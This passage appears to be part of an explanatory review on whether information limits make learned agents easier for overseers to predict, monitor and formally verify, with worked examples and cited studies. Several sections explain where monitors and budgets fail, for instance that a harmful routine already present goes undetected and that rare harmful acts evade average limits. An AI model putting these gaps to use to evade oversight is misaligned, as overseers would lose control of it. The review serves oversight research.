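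Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. The main results were these:

| What changed | Share of error due to inconsistency |
|---|---|
| Questions on which models reason longer | Higher in every setting |
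| Longer-than-usual attempts at the same question or repair | Much higher, with similar accuracy |
| Larger Qwen3 models, easy MMLU questions | Lower |
| Larger Qwen3 models, hardest MMLU questions | About the same or higher, with a noisy trend |
| Larger reasoning budget, GPQA | Slightly lower, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini, GPQA | Lower |

The effect of size was similar in the Gemma 3 family, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. The researchers also trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent.

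The reasoning budget limits computation, so it differs from the three information budgets. Reducing it made errors slightly *less* consistent for most models. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget gives a model more chances to detect mistakes and backtrack.

Model size is a rough guide to description length, since a larger network has more weights to write down. The results don't support a general rule that smaller models fail more consistently, because on easy questions the larger models did.

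Other training may concentrate a model's answers. Hägele and colleagues cite Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025), who describe self-improvement as "sharpening", in which a model shifts probability towards its better replies. Hägele and colleagues still found a lot of variance in reasoning models. In an extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

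The study soon drew criticism on the forum LessWrong, where the user RobertM argued in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that it switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a model with tiny errors can be highly incoherent. In the comments, members of the research team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. They revised their blog post but defended the results, especially the link between longer reasoning and inconsistent errors.

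*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* questions what the link between longer attempts and greater variation means. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a short argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while longer arguments can support more. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whichever model answered them. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that a single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

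One test by Hägele and colleagues avoids the problem with the definition by measuring variety directly instead of as a share of the error. They converted each answer to an open-ended safety question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how spread out the answers were. With a few exceptions, questions that led to longer reasoning also produced more varied answers. Those questions may have a larger number of reasonable answers, but an observer would still find it harder to predict which one the model would give.

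## Whether the predictability helps people oversee learned agents

Someone overseeing a learned agent may want to forecast its next action, notice when it departs from its normal behaviour, prove that it always follows some rule, or know what it will do in new conditions. An information budget that makes one of these tasks easier can leave the others no easier, or make them harder.

### Forecasting what the agent will do

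A budget on state information helps an overseer who sees less than the agent, if the task has a good default action. An overseer who sees everything gains more from a penalty on the variety of actions or on the entropy rate. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' robot experiments, the entropy-rate penalty made movement far easier to predict, while a tighter limit on state information barely changed its predictability.

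An overseer often needs to predict the outcome rather than the exact action. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will arrive safely, not how it will steer at each bend. Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, therefore propose forecasting outcomes such as success and safety. They imagine six self-driving cars that all succeed 62.5% of the time. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy the weather is, so a simple formula with one input predicts each car's failures well. Two more cars require a formula with both inputs, and no simple formula works for the last two.

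Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor can reach within a given budget. That budget limits the *observer's* data, computing power or number of inputs, so it is separate from the three budgets on the agent. If success is partly random, even an observer with an unlimited budget makes errors. If a car arrives safely 70% of the time whatever the conditions, the best forecast is always 70%, which has an average squared error of 0.21.

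The same measure works for the switchboard with a shared desk. Suppose a manager knows what kind of call is coming in and wants to predict whether the operator will transfer it correctly. If the operator has no information limit, every transfer succeeds and the manager's error is zero. The error rises to 0.08 when the operator has 0.449 bits per call and to 0.125 when she has 0.174 bits. With no bits, the error is zero again, because she always gets bills and refunds right and always gets faults wrong.

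The manager can still use the operator with no information by giving her only bills and refunds. Zhou and colleagues use the term *validity envelope* for a set of conditions like this, in which the system performs well enough and an observer can reliably predict its success. An agent that always fails is also perfectly predictable, but it has no useful envelope, so they look for the best trade-off between predictability and performance.

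Such forecasts don't require a limit on the agent. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a method that rates the demands of each task and compares them with a model's abilities. In tests on 15 language models and 63 tasks, it predicted success on individual questions better than methods that treat the model as a black box, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

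### Predictable and legible motion

People who work beside a robot may want to anticipate its movements from its goal, or work out its goal from its movements. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call motion *predictable* if it matches what people expect when they know the goal, and *legible* if it lets them identify the goal quickly. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

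Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* gives the example of a robot reaching for one of several objects. If the robot exaggerates its movement to the right, people can tell sooner that it is reaching for the object on the right, but it no longer takes the path they would have expected.

*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a robot could stray from the expected path. Exaggerating the motion made the robot's goal clearer to untrained observers up to that limit, but going further confused them and made them less confident about what the robot was doing. The limit works like a budget on divergence from a reference policy, here the expected motion, although it isn't measured in bits. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues) tested physical collaboration and found signs that legible motion helped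 people and robots work together more fluently.

A tight budget on state information can make a robot less legible. Suppose a robot is equally likely to reach for either of two objects, and its early movements carry 0.19 bits about which one it will reach for. An observer can guess the object correctly from those movements at most 75% of the time, however well they know the robot. If the robot starts every reach in the same way to save information, its first movements are easy to forecast but reveal nothing about which object it will reach for.

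### Noticing departures from normal behaviour

A change in an agent's behaviour is easier to notice when its usual behaviour is regular. Suppose an agent normally presses a certain button once in 1,000 steps, and after a fault it presses the button once in ten. An overseer who knows both rates gains an average of 0.53 bits of evidence of the fault per step, which is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old. After about 19 steps, the overseer has on average 10 bits of evidence, which multiplies the odds of a fault by about 1,000.

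Now suppose the agent normally presses the button half the time, and the fault raises this to 60%. The change is again about ten percentage points, but each step gives only 0.029 bits of evidence, so the overseer needs about 340 steps to be equally sure.

Penalties on action entropy or the entropy rate should therefore help with this job, and so should a state-information budget in tasks where it produces a regular default. The experimental support is indirect. In the highway experiment, an entropy-rate penalty on the agents roughly halved a network's typical error in predicting the next state, so a monitor could raise the alarm at smaller deviations, but the experiment didn't include a monitor or any faults.

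A budget on divergence from a reference policy limits how far an agent can depart from that policy, but it also limits the evidence that the agent has departed. On average, the evidence an overseer can get by comparing the agent's actions with the reference exactly equals the agent's divergence. In Cohen and colleagues' teaching experiment, a conversation that used the whole budget of 10 nats would typically multiply the odds that the teacher was no longer the reference model by about 22,000. An overseer would need to know the new policy to get that much evidence.

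An alarm for unusual behaviour also can't detect a harmful routine that the agent already had when the overseer recorded its normal behaviour, because the alarm counts that routine as normal.

### Turning a policy into a decision tree

Tests can reveal a failure, but *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) stresses that they can't rule one out. Formal verification instead uses mathematics to check every state in some range. This is slow for neural networks, so researchers often copy the network into a decision tree and check the tree.

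In a decision tree, the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pole is leaning by more than two degrees, determine the agent's action. The tree therefore divides the possible states into regions with straight edges, and the agent takes the same action everywhere within a region. A limit on the number of questions is a budget on the length of the tree's description.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, from which much of the later work descends:

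1. Train a neural network in the usual way, to serve as a teacher.
2. Let the teacher act, and record the states it reaches and what it does in them.
3. Train a tree to copy the teacher, giving most weight to states where the worst action would lose the most reward.
4. Let the tree act, add the states it reaches to the record together with the teacher's choices there, and train a new tree.
5. After many rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

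Step 4 is necessary because a tree's small errors can lead it into states that the teacher never visits. Step 3 keeps the tree small by concentrating its questions on states where mistakes matter. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and actions together) to match the teacher's perfect score, while an earlier method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues then checked a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. They wrote the game and the tree as a set of linear inequalities and used a solver to search for any starting position from which the paddle would miss. The tree had played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it.

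The researchers fixed this by adding one question at the top of the tree, and making the paddle slightly longer also worked. After each change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The neural network didn't have this fault, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had others. Because the proof applies only to the tree, only the tree should control the paddle.

Small trees are also much faster to check than neural networks. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a Pong state could change before the agent would choose a different action. This took under three seconds per state for the 769-node tree. A leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Its results were also less precise.

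### What checkers could prove by 2026

One of VIPER's first test problems was the pole-balancing task CartPole. A three-node tree earned the maximum reward, but Bastani and colleagues proved it safe for only ten steps, using simplified equations of motion.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extended such proofs in *VESPA*. Their checker begins with a box that contains every permitted starting state. It cuts the box wherever the tree changes its action, moves each piece forward one step, and repeats. If no piece ever leaves the safe region, the tree is safe from every start. The pieces can be slightly too large, so the checker may flag a safe tree as unsafe, but a "safe" verdict is a proof.

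They checked six CartPole policies that earned close to the maximum reward, three of them VIPER trees. All six passed for ten steps, but the checker couldn't prove any safe for 200 steps, and one passed for only 27 steps. In tests of one VIPER tree, only 12 of 100 million random starts led to a failure, so an ordinary test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly have found none.

VESPA also uses the failures it finds to retrain the tree. It traces each failure back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. On average, this raised the number of steps that the checker could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for retraining from ordinary starting states. The checker could not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, and in most runs it ran out of memory. On a second task, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, VESPA produced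 a fully proved policy in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for ordinary retraining.

These proofs need exact equations of motion and cover a fixed number of steps. Checking becomes harder as the tree grows and as the state includes more variables. A tight limit on description length therefore helps more than a limit on policy complexity. A tree with one question and two actions can have a policy complexity of one bit per decision, the maximum for two actions, and still be trivial to check.

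### A test with an information penalty

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, provide a more direct comparison. Teams of simulated drones searched a 20 × 20 grid for three targets and sent each other messages. In the main design, each message was one of 128 symbols, and training penalised the information that messages carried. The researchers trained decision trees to imitate the drones' networks, then checked whether the trees satisfied 18 properties, such as keeping the chance of a collision below 1%.

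| Design | Tree and network choose the same action | Properties satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 128 symbols, no information penalty | 97.2% | 16 of 18 |
| 128 symbols, penalty weight 0.01 | 97.9% | 16 of 18 |
| 128 symbols, penalty weight 0.1 | 97.5% | 16 of 18 |
| 64 symbols, penalty weight 0.01 | 95.8% | 15 of 18 |
| Continuous messages, TarMAC method | 86.3% | 14 of 18 |
| Continuous messages, CommNet method | 84.7% | 13 of 18 |

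Penalizing the information content of messages made almost no difference, but replacing continuous messages with discrete symbols helped a lot and also made checking three to four times as fast. Farooq and Iqbal caution that the advantage of symbols is specific to checkers that need a finite list of states.

In their results, the tree disagreed with the network on 2.1% of decisions, and an episode had 200 steps. This limits the network's extra chance of a collision only to 200 × 0.021 = 4.2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. In 10,000 simulated episodes, however, the networks' collision rate was close to the trees', at 0.2% compared with 0.3%. The trees' results are therefore evidence of how the networks behave, though not proof.

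Each of the drones' trees had about 1,800 questions. A computer can check a tree that large, but a person can't work through it by hand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this objection to VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so smaller trees are sometimes possible.

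### Knowing what the agent will do in new conditions

An overseer may have watched an agent for years and still not know how it will respond to a change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much past behaviour can reveal. They make three main assumptions:

- The agent acts as if it had a model of cause and effect and chose whatever that model predicts will have the highest average utility.
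- The model is right about the effects of each decision in the original environment. They call such an agent *grounded*.
- The overseer has seen the results of every available decision in that environment, including the utility the agent received.

An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the overseer can rule out at least one decision. It is *strongly predictable* if the overseer can rule out all but one.

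Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In the original population, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. Treatment A works for all of those patients and B works for half of them. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. The overseer can't rule out B, even though A looks like the obvious choice.

The overseer has never seen how the other 60% of patients respond to either treatment with their blood pressure changed, so the AI's model could predict anything for them. In the worst case for A, the model predicts that A helps none of them and B helps all of them. A then works for 40% of all patients and B for 20% + 60% = 80%. If the model predicts the opposite, A works for everyone and B for 20%. Both models fit everything the overseer has seen.

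Their main theorem turns this reasoning into an exact test. Here P(z) is the share of patients who already had the new blood pressure, and p_A and p_B are the shares of all patients who had it and recovered on each treatment. If the agent has no other information about the patient, the overseer can rule out B exactly when

p_A − [p_B + 1 − P(z)] > 0.

The first term is A's worst case and the bracket is B's best case. In the example, the result is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If 90% of patients had already had the new blood pressure, the result would be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35, and the overseer could rule out B. The general theorem also covers agents that see other facts about each patient.

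The overseer can predict more if the agent is grounded in several environments, because fewer models fit. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the overseer and the agent know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, the overseer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the past data are.

### Bounded agents are harder to predict

Bellot and colleagues also consider a bounded agent, which reliably rejects an option only if another is better by more than some margin. The overseer can then rule out a decision only if the test result exceeds that margin, instead of zero. With a margin of 0.4, the overseer can no longer rule out treatment B based on a result of 0.35.

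"Bounded" here means poor at telling similar options apart, not limited in bits. The best policy under an information penalty has a related weakness, though, because it always leaves some probability on every action in its default. Suppose an agent's default is an even split between A and B, and it values A more highly by 0.35. At β = ln 9, it still chooses B 32% of the time.

A budget on description length is more promising for predicting behavior in new conditions, because an overseer who has the complete rule can apply it in any state. Knowing only that a short rule exists helps less. Bellot and colleagues' two models of the medical AI are about equally simple, so a preference for short descriptions wouldn't help an overseer choose between them. Training can also leave open which goal a short program pursues, as with the agent that learned to reach red doors.

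A divergence budget helps if the overseer knows how the reference policy behaves in the new conditions. If the reference policy imitates trusted people, Cohen and colleagues' argument applies, and the policy may be least reliable in those conditions.

### Rare acts under an average budget

Policy complexity is an average over decisions, so a budget on it hardly restricts what an agent does on rare occasions. Suppose an agent always takes action a1, except in one state that comes up once in 10,000 decisions, where it takes a2. Its policy complexity is

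0.0001 × log₂ 10,000 + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

A budget of 0.1 bits per decision is nearly 70 times what this policy needs. If action a2 wipes a database, an agent following this policy and making 10,000 decisions a day will wipe about one database a day.

A penalty on information is somewhat stricter than a fixed budget. The act uses about 15 bits each time it occurs. With a penalty of 0.32 units of reward per bit, always taking a2 in that state is better than never taking it only if each act earns at least 4.7 units more than a1 would. A penalty can therefore discourage rare acts that bring small gains, but those that bring the largest gains remain worthwhile.

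A limit that applies to every state separately is much stronger. For example, a designer could require that no action is ever more than eight times as likely in any state as it is on average:

π(a|s) ≤ 8 P(a) for every s and a.

An agent that takes a2 in only one state in 10,000 breaks this rule, because a2 is 10,000 times as likely in that state as it is on average. Under the rule, every action the agent uses must have some chance of being taken in at least an eighth of its decisions. This also rules out useful rare actions, such as sounding a fire alarm.

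### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a worst-case limit that doesn't depend on how common an action is in the agent's own behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, illustrates the problem with an agent that has to make money on the stock market. The agent may cause a market crash if its goal doesn't mention crashes.

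Taylor's solution, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution γ(a), such as the plans a trusted trader might make. It ranks the plans by expected reward and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ. Each plan it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. So for any harm c(a) that is never negative,

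average harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a).

If q is 1% and the trader's plans cause an average of £1 of unforeseen damage, the quantilizer's plans cause at most £100 on average. If the trader would crash the market once in a million plans, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The designers don't have to describe the harm or even think of it beforehand. A limit on average KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because the agent can use most of its budget on one very unlikely plan.

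The bound depends on the base distribution being safe enough, and it weakens quickly over repeated choices. If the agent quantilizes ten actions at 1% each, a harmful sequence can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Designers would therefore need to apply the method to complete plans, much as Cohen and colleagues advise limiting the total divergence over a conversation.

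The cap applies to good plans too. If the trader would think of a brilliant and harmless plan once in a million attempts, the quantilizer uses it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Raising q makes the agent safer but less capable, and *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests choosing q according to how much risk people will accept. The explainer also describes quantilizers as still theoretical.

The method also does not make behaviour easy to forecast. If the base has 1,024 equally likely plans and q is 1/16, the quantilizer chooses at random among 64 plans, which leaves an observer with 6 bits of uncertainty. An overseer can be confident that serious harm is unlikely and still not know what the agent will do.

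Any worst-case limit is also harder to train than an average one. An agent's ordinary experience gives a good estimate of its average policy complexity, but a random sample of 1,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing a state that comes up once in 10,000. A checker like VESPA's can search for such states deliberately if the designers know the exact rules of the environment. With a quantilizer whose q is 1%, only about one in 100 plans sampled from the base is acceptable.

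### Predictable harm, lost reward and changed conditions

Even if a budget makes an agent predictable, the agent may be predictably harmful. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher was easy to predict and useless to the student. Predictability can still help, because an overseer who knows when an agent will fail can keep it out of those situations. For example, if a car fails only on winding roads, the overseer can keep it on straight ones, but no road would be safe if the car failed just as often without any pattern. This works only if the overseer recognises the outcome as harmful and can act on the forecast in time.

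The reward lost to compression is a practical obstacle. When König and colleagues retrained their CartPole trees, the average return fell from 496 to 423. They suspect this was partly because their training episodes ended at step 200, while the return was measured over 500 steps. In Bastani and colleagues' experiments, a tree for the HalfCheetah robot had 9,757 nodes and still earned 4% less reward than the network it copied. A company that gives up reward may lose customers to one that doesn't, especially since customers can easily compare average performance but are unlikely to notice a failure that happens 12 times in 100 million.

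The loss isn't inevitable, however. The Pong trees matched their teacher's perfect score, retraining raised the return on the valley task from 84 to 92, and the highway agents with an entropy-rate penalty earned more reward per episode. König and colleagues expect safety-critical applications to require a proof before anyone uses a policy. Such a requirement would make a small loss of reward easier to accept, because an agent without a proof could not be sold.

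Finally, an agent that meets its budget in training may exceed it once people use the agent, because policy complexity depends on how common each state is. If the rare state in which the agent takes a2 comes to account for half of its decisions, policy complexity rises from 0.0015 bits to 1 bit, although the policy hasn't changed.

Designers can avoid this by building the limit into the agent. Whatever conditions it meets, a drone that can send only 128 different symbols never conveys more than 7 bits per message, and a tree with 15 questions stays that size. For a divergence budget, a monitor that has the reference policy can compare the probabilities that the agent and the reference policy give each action as the agent runs. Farooq and Iqbal recommend combining proofs with monitoring of this general kind, because their own results cover only drones that start at random positions, not those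 that start in a cluster or next to the boundary. A built-in limit still caps how many bits the agent can use in such cases, but the overseer has to find out which situations the agent will use those bits to tell apart.
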